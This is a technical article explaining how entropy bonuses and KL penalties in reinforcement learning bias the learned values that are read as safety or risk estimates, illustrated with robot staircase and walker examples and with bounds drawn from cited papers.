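# How maximum-entropy regularization biases safety-relevant value estimates

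## What a regularized value measures and what a risk estimate should measure

In reinforcement learning, a type of machine learning, a program called the agent learns by trial and error to collect as much numerical reward as it can over time. Engineers train robot controllers this way, and AI companies use it to fine-tune language models. Most of these methods learn both a way of acting and a value, which is a prediction of how much reward will follow from a given situation. Falls, collisions and harmful answers usually carry negative reward, so it is natural to read a learned value as a rough safety estimate, where a high value suggests that little will go wrong.

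The value can't be read that way in many popular methods, because they maximize reward plus a regularizer, an extra term that rewards the agent for acting randomly or penalizes it for moving away from an earlier policy. The regularizer helps exploration and steadies training, but it also becomes part of the learned value, which then reflects both what will happen to the agent and how training rewards or penalizes its way of acting. Depending on the regularizer, this can make danger look smaller than it is, or much larger.

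### A robot near a staircase

A delivery robot that works on an upper floor can serve as an example. At each time step it is in a state $s$ (its position, heading and speed), takes an action $a$ (a steering command), receives a reward $r(s,a)$ and moves to a next state $s'$ that depends partly on chance. Its policy $\pi$ gives the probability $\pi(a\mid s)$ of each action in each state. The reward might be +1 for delivering a parcel and −10 for falling down the stairs. An episode is one run, which ends when the robot delivers the parcel or falls, and the robot receives no reward after that.

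A reward $t$ steps away carries the weight $\gamma^t$, where the discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1. The plain value of a policy is its expected discounted reward:

$$V^\pi(s)=\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t r(s_t,a_t)\;\Big|\;s_0=s\Big]$$

The action value $Q^\pi(s,a)$ is the same sum when the robot starts with action $a$ and follows $\pi$ from then on. In practice, a neural network called the critic learns to predict $Q$ through Bellman backups. After each recorded step, training moves the prediction for $(s,a)$ towards the reward just received plus $\gamma$ times the critic's own prediction for the next step. The superscript $\pi$ shows that the value depends on the policy. For example, the value of being on a staircase landing differs between a careful policy and a reckless one.

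Safety work often leaves failures out of the reward and counts them as a separate cost. *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues, 2025) describes the standard problem as maximizing expected discounted reward while keeping expected discounted cost under a set limit. A common method subtracts a multiple of the cost from the reward and raises the multiplier while the policy exceeds the limit. A cost critic predicts future cost just as an ordinary critic predicts future reward.

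### Three ways to score risk

Failure probability is the chance that a policy ever reaches a failure state, here the bottom of the stairs. Kushwaha and colleagues fit it into the cost framework by setting the cost to 1 on entering a failure state and 0 otherwise. Expected discounted cost is then "essentially" the discounted probability of failure. Two conditions hide in that "essentially". One is that failure must end the count, or a robot that lies at the bottom of the stairs for fifty steps could go on running up cost. Srinivasan, Eysenbach and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to be Safe*, build this into the update for their safety critic, a network that predicts failure:

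$$Q_{\text{safe}}(s,a)=I(s)+(1-I(s))\,\gamma\,\mathbb{E}\big[Q_{\text{safe}}(s',a')\big]$$

Here $I(s)$ is 1 in a failure state and 0 elsewhere, so the factor $1-I(s)$ cuts off everything after the failure. The risk critic in *MESA* (2021), a method for adapting safely to changed conditions, has a similar factor. The other condition is mild discounting. With $\gamma=0.99$, a fall that is certain to happen at step 100 gets a value of only $0.99^{100}$, or about 0.37. Such a critic underestimates the risk of distant failures even without a regularizer, so entropy does not cause that part of the bias.

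Expected discounted cost is more general because costs can reflect severity, such as 1 for scraping a wall and 100 for wrecking the robot. It multiplies the severity of each outcome by how often it happens, so a policy that constantly scrapes the wall can score the same as one that very rarely wrecks the robot.

Conditional value at risk (CVaR) is the mean cost of the worst outcomes, such as the worst 1% of episodes. Suppose a robot falls once in 1,000 runs, the fall costs 100, and the other runs cost nothing. The expected cost is 0.1 per run, but the CVaR is 10, because the worst 1% is ten runs and one of them contains the fall. *Safety-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Post-Training Reachability Verification for Robot Navigation* (2026) limits the CVaR of undiscounted episode cost and uses a discounted cost critic only as a surrogate for learning, so the critic predicts a different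 quantity from the one the method limits.

### The entropy bonus and the KL penalty

The entropy of a policy in a state measures how random its action choice is:

$$\mathcal{H}(\pi(\cdot\mid s))=-\sum_a \pi(a\mid s)\log\pi(a\mid s)$$

A policy's entropy in a state, $\mathcal{H}(\pi(\cdot\mid s))$, is zero when the policy always takes the same action there and $\log n$ when it picks evenly among $n$ actions (about 2.30 for ten actions, using natural logarithms). Maximum-entropy reinforcement learning adds this entropy to the reward at every step, weighted by a temperature $\alpha$, so it maximizes the expected discounted sum of $r(s_t,a_t)+\alpha\,\mathcal{H}(\pi(\cdot\mid s_t))$.

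A KL penalty measures a policy's randomness relative to a fixed reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. The Kullback–Leibler divergence $\text{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})$ is the average of $\log\pi(a)-\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(a)$ over actions drawn from $\pi$. It is zero when the two policies agree and positive otherwise. The objective becomes reward minus $\beta$ times this divergence, where $\beta$ is the KL coefficient. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) describes the usual version for language models, in which the reference is the pretrained model and an action is a whole generated text.

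Soft values follow the same bookkeeping. The soft Bellman backup with an entropy bonus reads

$$Q(s,a)=r(s,a)+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{s'}[V(s')],\qquad V(s)=\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi}\big[Q(s,a)-\alpha\log\pi(a\mid s)\big]$$

The average of $-\log\pi(a\mid s)$ over the policy's own choices is the policy's entropy at $s$. The soft $Q$ of an action excludes the entropy of the current choice but includes the entropy of every later one, so soft $Q$ equals plain $Q$ for an action that ends the episode.

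For the best policy under the regularized objective, the soft value has a closed form. Haarnoja, Tang and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with Deep Energy-Based Policies*, prove it for continuous actions, with an integral where discrete actions have a sum:

$$V^*(s)=\alpha\log\sum_a\exp\!\big(Q^*(s,a)/\alpha\big),\qquad \pi^*(a\mid s)=\exp\!\big((Q^*(s,a)-V^*(s))/\alpha\big)$$

The value is a log-sum-exp, a smooth approximation of the maximum that converges to it as $\alpha$ goes to zero. The policy is a softmax of $Q/\alpha$, so every action gets some probability and better actions get exponentially more. The average over next states stays outside the logarithm, and backups that move it inside give too much weight to lucky outcomes.

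Schulman, Chen and Abbeel (2017), in *Equivalence Between Policy Gradients and Soft Q-Learning*, give a short derivation of the KL version for a single decision. Define a candidate policy $\pi^*(a)$ proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}(a)\exp(r(a)/\beta)$. Writing out the divergence between any policy $\pi$ and this candidate, then rearranging, gives

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[r]-\beta\,\text{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})=\beta\log\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}}\big[\exp(r(a)/\beta)\big]-\beta\,\text{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$$

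Only the last term depends on $\pi$, and it is zero exactly when $\pi=\pi^*$. So the optimal policy is the reference policy times $\exp(r/\beta)$, rescaled to sum to one, and its soft value is the log-mean-exp on the right. Korbak and colleagues arrive at the same policy for language models. The optimal value with a KL penalty differs from the one with an entropy bonus only in that the exponentials are averaged under the reference policy instead of summed.

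A penalty of −10 is large or small only relative to the temperature $\alpha$. In *Soft Actor-Critic*, Haarnoja, Zhou and colleagues (2018) drop $\alpha$ from their equations because dividing the rewards by $\alpha$ has the same effect. They also find the algorithm particularly sensitive to the scale of the reward. When rewards are small, the policy becomes nearly uniform and fails to exploit them.

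That algorithm, soft actor-critic (SAC), is a standard method for continuous control. It stores past steps in a buffer and trains two critics and an actor, the network that represents the policy. Entropy appears in both the critics' target and the actor's loss. In the form that Bista (2026) gives in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning*, each critic learns towards the target $r+\gamma(1-d)\big[\min_i Q_i(s',a')-\alpha\log\pi(a'\mid s')\big]$, where $d$ is 1 if the episode has ended and $a'$ is a fresh action from the current policy. Using the smaller of the two critics' predictions guards against overestimation. The actor minimizes $\alpha\log\pi(a\mid s)-\min_i Q_i(s,a)$. The entropy term in the actor's loss changes how the robot acts in its current state, while the one in the critics' target changes what the critics estimate, because an action's value then includes a bonus for the policy's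 randomness in later states. Haarnoja and colleagues wanted both effects. In the policy, entropy keeps the spread of actions from collapsing too early, and in the value function it raises the value of regions that lead to high-entropy behavior.

An agent can be trained with an entropy bonus and still have a critic that predicts ordinary value, without the bonus. *Dissecting Discrete Soft Actor-Critic* (Asad, Babanezhad and Vaswani, 2025) studies a version of SAC for discrete actions in which the actor's and critic's entropy terms have separate coefficients. Setting the critic's coefficient to zero while keeping the actor's entropy term substantially improved scores across 20 Atari games, with five random seeds each. The experiment measured game scores, not the accuracy of the values, but with a zero coefficient and exact evaluation, the critic converges to the ordinary $Q$ of the current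 stochastic policy. Srinivasan and colleagues take a similar approach to risk. They train the policy with SAC but include no entropy term in the safety critic's update.

### Three comparisons

Complaints about the bias of regularized values tend to run together three comparisons that have separate answers.

We can hold the policy fixed and compare its soft value with its plain value. The robot behaves the same way in both cases, so the values differ only by the discounted regularizer. This is the relevant difference whenever someone reads a trained critic as a forecast.

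Another comparison scores both policies on plain reward and measures how much lower the optimal policy for the regularized problem scores than the optimal policy for the unregularized one. Müller and Cayci (2024) study this loss in *Optimal Rates of Convergence for Entropy Regularization in Discounted Markov Decision Processes*. It can't be negative, because no policy beats the unregularized optimum on plain reward, and it shrinks to zero as the temperature does. Lower reward doesn't necessarily mean higher risk, though. If the reward leaves out some kind of failure, the regularized policy may commit that failure more or less often than the unregularized one.

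Finally, the critic describes the policy used in training, which samples its actions, but the policy someone actually runs may be different. For evaluation, Haarnoja and colleagues use the mean of SAC's action distribution to approximate its most likely action, and report that this can give better returns. Eysenbach and Levine (2019) point out in *If MaxEnt RL is the Answer, What is the Question?* that many papers in the field do the same, and take this as a sign that the random policy "is not what should be optimized".

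Switching from the sampled policy to the mode policy, which always takes the most likely action, can make the robot safer or less safe. The mode policy avoids the occasional bad action that sampling produces. But suppose the robot can choose among ten steering commands, the reward ignores falls, and the one command that leads over the edge earns 0.1 more than the rest because that route is shorter. At $\alpha=1$, the sampled policy takes that command about 11% of the time, while the mode policy takes it every time.

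Srinivasan and colleagues faced the same question when choosing which policy to train their safety critic for. They argue that a critic trained on everything SAC had tried would be too pessimistic, because in the early data reckless actions follow even cautious ones. They therefore train it on data from policies that the critic itself already restricts.

### Which way the first gap points

For a fixed policy the sign of the gap follows from the definitions. With an entropy bonus,

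$$V^\pi_{\text{soft}}(s)-V^\pi(s)=\alpha\,\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\,\mathcal{H}(\pi(\cdot\mid s_t))\Big]$$

If the actions are discrete, every probability is at most 1, so every $-\log\pi(a\mid s)$ is at least 0 and the entropy is never negative. The soft value is therefore at least the plain value. As a forecast of reward, it is optimistic, or exact if the policy is deterministic. Its maximum error depends on the temperature, the number of actions and the discount factor.

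The argument fails for continuous actions, because a probability density can exceed 1. A uniform choice from an interval of width $w$ has entropy $\log w$, which is negative for any interval narrower than 1. SAC commonly adjusts its temperature to hold the policy's entropy near a target, and Bista gives the usual default target as minus the number of action dimensions, which is −6 for a robot arm with six joints. Once the arm's policy reaches that target, the entropy bonus becomes a penalty of $6\alpha$ per step, and the soft value is pessimistic. A policy spread evenly over the same arm's full range, −1 to 1 in each joint, has an entropy of $6\log 2$, about +4.2, so the gap can change sign during one training run. The gap also depends on units, since measuring an action in centimeters instead of meters raises its entropy by $\log 100$, about 4.6, without changing how the robot moves.

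With a KL penalty, the soft value is never above the plain value, because the divergence is never negative for discrete or continuous actions. Müller and Cayci state the relation as an identity: regularized reward equals plain reward minus the weight times the divergence, averaged over the states the policy visits. They still use the term entropy regularization in their title, and Schulman and colleagues warn that they use "entropy" to mean relative entropy, which is the KL divergence. A reader who relies on the name alone can easily get the direction of the error backwards.

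Entropy and KL regularization are easy to confuse because they are related. When the reference policy is uniform over $n$ actions, $\text{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})=\log n-\mathcal{H}(\pi)$. Schulman and colleagues and *Information asymmetry in KL-regularized RL* (2019) both note that a uniform reference recovers the entropy objective up to a constant. Adding the same constant at every step of a fixed-length episode changes the value but not the best policy.

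### Ten actions, one of them fatal

Suppose the robot is on the landing at the top of the stairs and can choose among ten steering commands. Nine are safe and give a reward of 0, while the tenth sends it over the edge and gives a reward of −10. The episode ends after one choice, and $\alpha=\beta=1$.

The optimal policy under the entropy bonus gives each command a probability proportional to $\exp(r)$. The nine safe commands have weight 1 each and the fatal one has weight $e^{-10}\approx 0.000045$, so the robot falls with probability $0.000045/9.000045$, about 0.000005. A KL penalty towards the uniform policy multiplies every weight by 1/10, which cancels when the weights are normalized, so the optimal policy is the same. The policy's plain value is −10 times the failure probability, about −0.00005.

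Both soft values are far from that. With the entropy bonus, the value is $\log 9.000045\approx +2.20$, which is higher than the best reward the landing can yield, 0. With the KL penalty, it is $\log(9.000045/10)\approx -0.105$. Someone who knew that a fall gives a reward of −10 and every other outcome gives 0 would infer from −0.105 a failure probability of about 1%, roughly 2,000 times the true figure. They could not infer any probability from +2.20. The difference of $\log 10$ between the two soft values carries no information about the stairs.

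Raising both coefficients to 5 makes the policy more random and the robot much less safe.

| Quantity | α = β = 1 | α = β = 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Failure probability | 0.000005 | 0.015 |
| Mean cost of the worst 1% of trials | 0.005 | 10 |
| Plain value | −0.00005 | −0.148 |
| Soft value with entropy bonus | +2.20 | +11.06 |
| Soft value with KL penalty | −0.105 | −0.452 |

Falls become about 3,000 times as likely, yet the soft value with the entropy bonus rises fivefold. The KL version moves in the right direction, and its overstatement of the risk shrinks to a factor of three. The other two comparisons look harmless in this example. At a temperature of 1, the regularized optimum earns 0.00005 less plain reward than a policy that never falls, and the mode policy picks a safe command and never falls.

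Entropy in the critic's target also changes the robot's behavior. In an extended version of the example, the robot first chooses between going to the landing and taking a doorway so narrow that it allows only one command, which is safe and earns 0. There is no discounting, and the temperature is still 1. A critic with entropy in its target assigns +2.20 to the landing and 0 to the doorway, so the softmax sends the robot to the landing 90% of the time. With a plain critic and entropy only in the actor's loss, the two values are almost equal, and the robot chooses each option about half the time. With a KL penalty towards uniform choice at each step, the landing's share drops to 47%, because the penalty differs from an entropy bonus by $\log n$, which varies when states offer different numbers of actions. At a temperature of 5, the choice of critic starts to affect safety, and the robot falls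 in 1.3% of runs with the soft critic and 0.7% with the plain one.

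## How large the error can be

For a fixed policy with discrete actions, the soft value exceeds the plain value by the temperature $\alpha$ times the policy's discounted entropy. The entropy in one state is at most $\log|A|$, where $|A|$ is the number of actions, and the discount weights $1,\gamma,\gamma^2,\dots$ add up to $1/(1-\gamma)$. The soft value therefore overestimates the plain value by at most $\alpha\log|A|/(1-\gamma)$.

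The same number limits how much plain value the regularized optimum gives up. Let $\pi^*$ be the policy with the highest plain value and $\pi_\alpha$ the best policy under the entropy bonus. Then

$$V^{\pi^*}\;\le\;V^{\pi^*}_{\text{soft}}\;\le\;V^{\pi_\alpha}_{\text{soft}}\;\le\;V^{\pi_\alpha}+\frac{\alpha\log|A|}{1-\gamma}$$

Entropy is never negative here, so adding it can't lower the value of $\pi^*$. No policy has a higher soft value than $\pi_\alpha$, and the soft value of $\pi_\alpha$ exceeds its plain value by at most the amount above.

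With $\alpha=0.1$, ten actions and $\gamma=0.99$, the bound is $0.1\times 2.303/0.01$, or about 23. If the only reward is −100 for a failure, which ends the episode, a loss of 23 corresponds to 0.23 of extra discounted failure probability. The bound therefore allows the regularized optimum to have a discounted failure probability of about 0.23 even when some other policy never fails.

A robot can come close to that limit. Suppose it stands at a fork where half of the ten commands lead to a ledge and half to an open floor. On the ledge, nine of the ten commands cause a fall at every step, and the tenth is safe. On the open floor every command is harmless forever, but the robot has an 18% chance of falling on the way in. The plain optimum takes the ledge and never falls. The regularized optimum can collect almost no entropy on the ledge, while the open floor is worth 23 in entropy alone. After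 accounting for discounting and the risk of the fall, the floor is about 0.7 ahead, which at $\alpha=0.1$ is enough to send the robot there 99.9% of the time. A known theorem shows that entropy can mislead the optimal policy arbitrarily, but the plain value lost never exceeds the limit.

With a KL penalty, the bound depends on the reference policy. Müller and Cayci show that the loss is at most the penalty coefficient times the discounted divergence of an optimal policy from the reference. At $\beta=0.1$, the bound falls from 23 to about 1 if the reference already gives the right command a probability of 90% in every state, and rises to 138 if that probability is one in a million.

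### When the loss shrinks exponentially

The loss is often far below the linear bound. In the staircase example with a single choice among ten commands, the bound at $\alpha=1$ is 2.3 and the actual loss is 0.00005. Müller and Cayci prove that in any finite discounted problem where the robot can reach every state, the loss shrinks like $e^{-\Delta/\alpha}$ as the temperature $\alpha$ falls, up to a factor polynomial in $1/\alpha$. Here $\Delta$ is the smallest gap, across all states, in optimal plain value between the best action and a worse one. They also prove a lower bound with the same exponent, so the exponential rate cannot be improved.

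Their proof treats $t=1/\alpha$ as time and follows the optimal policy as the temperature falls. With values on the scale used above, its probabilities obey

$$\partial_t\,\pi_t(a\mid s)=A^{\pi_t}(s,a)\,\pi_t(a\mid s)$$

where the advantage $A^{\pi_t}(s,a)$ is the plain value of taking $a$ once and then following $\pi_t$, minus the plain value of following $\pi_t$ from the start. An action that is worse by $\delta$ loses probability at a rate that approaches $\delta$, so its probability decays like $e^{-\delta t}$. The advantages settle only gradually, with an error of order $1/t$, and those errors add up to the polynomial factor.

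As the temperature falls, the action with the smallest value gap is the last to lose its probability. This matters for safety because many dangerous actions are only slightly worse than safe ones. At $\alpha=0.1$, a command that always incurs a penalty of 100 has a relative weight of $e^{-1000}$. But if the robot chooses at every step between a safe command and a careless one that causes a fall once in 1,000 uses, the gap is only 0.1, and the robot picks the careless command 26% of the time. Its discounted failure probability is about 2.6%, and over 1,000 steps it falls in about 23% of runs. Lowering the temperature to 0.01 makes the discounted failure probability more than 5,000 times smaller. Making the failure penalty ten times larger would have the same effect, because it widens the gap.

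The exponential rate gives only a weak guarantee at ordinary temperatures. The upper bound includes a polynomial factor $t^c$, where $c$ is about 230 with ten actions, $\gamma=0.99$, a uniform reference and a deterministic optimum. At $\alpha=0.1$, the exponential outweighs this factor only if $\Delta$ exceeds about 59. With a failure penalty of 100, every suboptimal action would have to raise the discounted failure probability by at least 0.59. For smaller $\Delta$, the linear bound is more useful until the temperature is very low.

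The rate also does not apply to the soft value's error as a forecast of future reward. If nine commands are equally safe at every step, the robot chooses evenly among them no matter how low the temperature is. The forecast error is then $\alpha\log 9/(1-\gamma)$, or 22 at $\alpha=0.1$, and shrinks only in proportion to $\alpha$. A policy can therefore be almost perfectly safe while its critic's estimate of future reward is still far off.

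### Limits on cost

Ying, Ding and Lavaei (2022), in *A Dual Approach to Constrained Markov Decision Processes with Entropy Regularization*, study problems with a limit on expected cost. They add entropy to the reward but leave the constraint unchanged, so the exact solution of their regularized problem satisfies the true limit at any temperature. By the argument above, that solution loses at most $\alpha\log|A|/(1-\gamma)$ of reward. Violations arise because training finds only an approximate solution.

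Suppose a robot chooses between a slow route with no reward or cost and a fast route with a reward of 1 and a cost of 1, and its expected cost may not exceed 0.2. It should take the fast route 20% of the time. Let $\lambda$ be the multiplier on cost that training adjusts. Without entropy regularization, the robot always takes the fast route when $\lambda$ is below 1 and never takes it when $\lambda$ is above 1, so training can swing between the two.

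Lu, Lin and colleagues (2026) show this oscillation on a two-action problem in *Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs*. They point out that the standard guarantees cover only a mixture, in which the operator draws one of the policies from training at random and runs it. The mixture can meet the limit on average even when the drawn policy breaks it badly. Their own results concern the "last iterate", the final policy from training.

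With entropy regularization, the robot's behavior changes smoothly with $\lambda$, and it now takes the fast route with probability $1/(1+e^{(\lambda-1)/\alpha})$. This probability equals 0.2 at only one value of $\lambda$, which is about 1.14 when $\alpha=0.1$. If training stops with $\lambda$ too low by 0.05, the robot takes the fast route 29% of the time. At $\alpha=0.01$, the same error raises this to 97%. A lower temperature reduces the lost reward but makes compliance with the constraint much more sensitive to errors in $\lambda$.

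The general bounds have the same trade-off. For each multiplier, the dual function gives the highest achievable value of regularized reward minus $\lambda$ times the cost above the limit, and training looks for the multiplier that minimizes it. Suppose training gets within $g$ of that minimum. With entropy in the objective, a policy that differs from the best response to a multiplier loses $\alpha$ times its discounted KL divergence from that response, and a KL divergence grows at least with the square of the distance between two policies. A small $g$ therefore keeps the trained policy within a distance of order $\sqrt{g/\alpha}$ of the exact regularized solution, which respects the limit. For rewards and costs between 0 and 1 per step, the proof by Lu and colleagues gives

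$$\text{violation}\;\le\;\frac{\sqrt2}{(1-\gamma)^{3/2}}\sqrt{\frac{g}{\alpha}}$$

At $\gamma=0.99$ the constant is about 1,400. To guarantee a violation of at most 0.01 at $\alpha=0.1$, training would have to reduce $g$ to about $5\times10^{-12}$. Real violations may be far smaller than the bound, but the bound is too loose to certify a robot at that discount factor.

The earlier bound from Ying and colleagues is looser and assumes that every policy visits every state with at least some minimum discounted frequency. Lu and colleagues drop this assumption, which fits safety work badly. Engineers can satisfy it by starting training episodes in every state, but that includes the bottom of the stairs, where a safe robot should never be. Ying and colleagues' bound also depends on the minimum frequency. With ten actions and 1,000 states at $\gamma=0.99$, its constant is at least 80 times the one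 above.

Setting $\alpha\le\varepsilon(1-\gamma)/\log|A|$ keeps the reward loss below a tolerance $\varepsilon$. With ten actions, $\gamma=0.99$ and values that run from 0 to 100, a tolerance of 1 gives a temperature of about 0.004. The temperature must shrink in proportion to the tolerance, and because the violation depends on $g/\alpha$, the allowed $g$ shrinks with the cube of the tolerance. In the basic method of Lu and colleagues, the number of policy updates then grows like $1/\varepsilon^4$, ignoring logarithms, so halving the tolerance takes about 16 times as many updates.

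Adding a quadratic penalty on the multiplier reduces this to $1/\varepsilon^2$. The penalty holds the multiplier slightly too low, so even the exact solution can exceed the limit, and the penalty's weight has to shrink with $\varepsilon$ too. A simpler variant, with one policy update for each multiplier update, needs about $1/\varepsilon^{3.5}$ from a good starting point. The experiments cover small problems with finitely many states, and large control tasks are left to future work. All of these bounds also assume that the cost estimate contains no entropy.

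### Soft values as worst cases

Brekelmans, Genewein and colleagues (2022), in *Your Policy Regularizer is Secretly an Adversary*, give regularized values a more reassuring interpretation. They imagine an opponent who sees the policy and then changes the rewards to hurt it. With a KL penalty, the soft value of a policy equals its plain value under the worst change the opponent can make:

$$V^\pi_{\text{soft}}(s)=\min_{\delta}\;\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\big(r(s_t,a_t)-\delta(s_t,a_t)\big)\Big],\qquad \sum_a\pi_{\text{ref}}(a\mid s)\,e^{\delta(s,a)/\beta}\le 1\ \text{ in every state}$$

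The opponent's best choice is $\delta=\beta\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$, whose average under the policy equals the KL penalty. If the permitted changes included the mistakes engineers make when writing rewards, they could rely on a soft value as a lower bound.

The condition always permits the original reward ($\delta=0$), so the soft value is still a lower bound when that reward is right. The condition is otherwise restrictive, because the opponent can't lower the reward of one action without raising that of another in the same state.

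On the landing with ten commands, $\beta=1$ and a uniform reference, the soft value was −0.105. Suppose one of the nine commands assumed to be safe scrapes the wall, with a penalty of 1, and the other rewards are correct. The robot uses that command one time in nine, so its true plain value is −0.111, which is below the soft value that was supposed to be a lower bound. If the command instead causes a fall, the true value is −1.11. Even an opponent who raised every other reward without limit could lower this command's reward by at most $\beta\log 10$, or 2.3, which is much less than the penalty for a fall.

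The worst permitted change lowers each safe command's reward by 0.105 and raises the fatal command's from −10 to −0.105. The soft value on the landing thus protects against a world in which walking off the edge is barely penalized. Brekelmans and colleagues show the same pattern in a grid world with a reward of +5 at the goal and −1 for stepping in water. Next to the goal, the worst-case change lowers the reward for moving towards the goal and raises the reward for moving towards the water.

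An entropy bonus gives an even less useful guarantee. The reference probabilities drop out of the condition, which becomes $\sum_a e^{\delta(s,a)/\alpha}\le 1$. The set no longer contains the reward that engineers trained on, because at $\delta=0$ the sum equals the number of actions. In the landing example, the worst reward in the set gives +2.20 for every command, including the fatal one. The policy earns at least its soft value under every reward in the set, but only because those rewards are so high.

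### Changes in how the world responds

A robot may also fail because the world behaves differently after training. Eysenbach and Levine (2021), in *Maximum Entropy RL (Provably) Solves Some Robust RL Problems*, extend the worst-case argument from rewards to dynamics, the probabilities $p(s'\mid s,a)$ of the next state. They take $\alpha=1$, episodes of $T$ steps and a reward that is always positive, and they train on a more pessimistic reward:

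$$\bar r=\tfrac1T\log r(s,a)+\mathcal{H}\big(p(\cdot\mid s,a)\big)$$

If $J(\pi;p,r)$ is the expected undiscounted sum of reward and entropy, their theorem states that

$$\min_{\tilde p}\;J(\pi;\tilde p,r)\;\ge\;T\exp\!\big(J(\pi;p,\bar r)\big)$$

for all new dynamics $\tilde p$ within a certain budget. The budget limits the average, over episodes under the old dynamics, of the summed logarithm of an integral of $p/\tilde p$. For discrete actions it is at least the policy's entropy over the episode, so more random policies come with a larger set of permitted changes. The changes can be large in a few states or small in many. In a one-dimensional example, the new dynamics can be noisier and can also shift each next state by an amount that grows roughly with the square root of the budget.

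This doesn't make an ordinary soft critic a safe lower bound, because the guarantee requires the pessimistic reward. Eysenbach and Levine state that maximum-entropy training is not robust for the reward it trains on. Computing the pessimistic reward requires knowing how random the dynamics are, unless they are equally random everywhere. The left side of the inequality also still includes entropy. A corollary removes the entropy but replaces the intended reward with the worst one from the reward set, which has the problem just described.

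The theorem also doesn't cover some abrupt physical changes. If a locked door makes a previously possible transition impossible in a state that the robot visits, the ratio $p/\tilde p$ is infinite there and no finite budget covers the change. The experiments are more encouraging. In one, a robot arm had to insert a peg into a hole, and the researchers searched for the most harmful displacement of the hole. Policies trained with and without entropy regularization both succeeded nearly every time when the displacement was small. At 1.5 and 2 cm, only the maximum-entropy policy worked, and neither worked at larger displacements.

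In another task, the robot pushed a puck to a goal, and a new barrier blocked the usual path. The standard policy almost always hit the barrier, while the maximum-entropy policy often got around it because it had learned many routes. This improves average reward, but an operator who cares about collisions would still want to know how often the robot hits the barrier. The theorems concern expected total reward, which can be high even if disasters occasionally happen. They also don't cover the mode policy, which gives up the variety of routes that helped here. A fall that the reward omits stays outside both sets, because penalizing it means lowering one action's reward with nothing to offset the change.

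The robustness also depends on a high temperature. When Eysenbach and Levine moved the puck partway through an episode, only the policy trained with the highest temperature coped with the bigger disturbances. However, the bounds on lost value are tighter at low temperatures. At the $\alpha=1$ of their theorems, with ten actions and $\gamma=0.99$, the linear bound is 230. That is more than twice the size of the −100 penalty for a failure, so the bound is too loose to rule out even a policy that is certain to fail.

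## Entropy that is collected only until an episode ends

The bound $\alpha\log|A|/(1-\gamma)$ assumes that the robot collects entropy forever. But most training episodes end, and the standard SAC target then omits all later rewards and entropy bonuses. Because a policy earns an entropy bonus at each step until the episode ends, its soft value depends on how long the episode lasts. Yu, Zhang and Xu (2022) call this reward inflation in *Do You Need the Entropy Reward (in Practice)?*.

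Suppose a policy has the same entropy $h$ in every state and the episode lasts $T$ steps. The soft value then differs from the plain value by

$$V^\pi_{\text{soft}}-V^\pi=\alpha h\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\frac{1-\gamma^T}{1-\gamma}\Big]$$

If $h$ is positive, the difference grows with $T$, and the agent gains by prolonging the episode. If $h$ is negative, which can happen only with continuous actions, each further step subtracts $\alpha|h|$ from the agent's regularized return, and the agent gains by ending the episode. Both incentives are the same whether the episode ends in a delivery or a fall.

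Recent SAC variants still work this way. *Revisiting Critic Estimation in Soft Actor-Critic Algorithms* (Kleuker, Ponse and colleagues, 2026) uses a multi-step target that adds entropy at every state along the way. When the next state is terminal, the target is just the last reward.

### The chain and the walker

Suppose an agent moves along a chain of five nodes. Each action is a number from −1 to 1, and anything below 0.8 moves the agent left. Each step has a reward of −0.05, the temperature is 0.2, and an agent that keeps moving left never finishes. Consider a policy that chooses uniformly among the "left" actions. Its entropy is $\log 1.8$, about 0.59, so the bonus is 0.118 per step, more than twice the cost of the step. At $\gamma=0.99$,

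$$V^\pi=\frac{-0.05}{0.01}=-5,\qquad V^\pi_{\text{soft}}=\frac{-0.05+0.118}{0.01}\approx+6.8$$

Walking straight to the end takes only a few steps, each with a penalty of 0.05, so finishing is clearly better than wandering under plain value. Under soft value, the reward for finishing would have to be around 7 to match wandering. The wandering policy's soft value changes sign at a temperature of about 0.085.

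Yu, Zhang and Xu report failure cases in episodic tasks, where the entropy reward can make the policy too optimistic or too pessimistic, and they recommend either of two changes to SAC. SACLite removes entropy from the critic's target but keeps it in the actor's loss, a change that Asad and colleagues later tested on Atari games. SACZero keeps entropy in the target but normalizes it to a mean of zero. The wandering policy has the same entropy everywhere, so its normalized bonus is zero. Both variants therefore give it the correct value of −5, and the actor has an incentive to move right.

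A two-legged walker whose episodes end when it falls could go wrong in the same way. It might settle into the splits, a stable pose in which it can move its motors at random for a long time without going anywhere. An evaluator who counted only falls would score this policy well. In *Viability of Future Actions*, Massiani, von Rohr and colleagues (2025) saw something similar with a one-legged hopping robot, which stood still after some training runs at high temperatures.

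### When the end is a failure, a success or a time limit

The effect on risk depends on what ends the episode and on the sign of the entropy. For example, suppose a walking robot has six motors, each with a range from −1 to 1. It receives no reward for walking. A fall ends the episode with a reward of −10, and switching itself off safely ends it with a reward of 0. A policy spread evenly over the full range has an entropy of +4.2, while the usual target entropy for automatic tuning is −6. The table uses $\alpha=0.1$ and $\gamma=0.99$ and leaves out the entropy of the current action, as soft $Q$ does.

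| Option | Plain value | Soft value, entropy +4.2 | Soft value, entropy −6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walk on and never fall | 0 | +41.2 | −59.4 |
| Walk on with a 1% chance of falling per step | −5.0 | +15.5 | −34.6 |
| Switch off at once | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Fall at once | −10 | −10 | −10 |

When entropy is positive, the soft value exaggerates the loss from falling. The gap between the safe walk and the risky one is 25.7 instead of 5.0, because a robot that falls also loses all the entropy it would have collected later. Massiani and colleagues describe ending the episode at failure as equivalent to an additional penalty that grows with the temperature, so a designer can use a smaller explicit penalty. This may make the trained robot more careful, but the critic is still useless as a forecast. A robot that is certain to fall, after 100 steps on average, has a value of +15.5 because it collects entropy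 until it falls.

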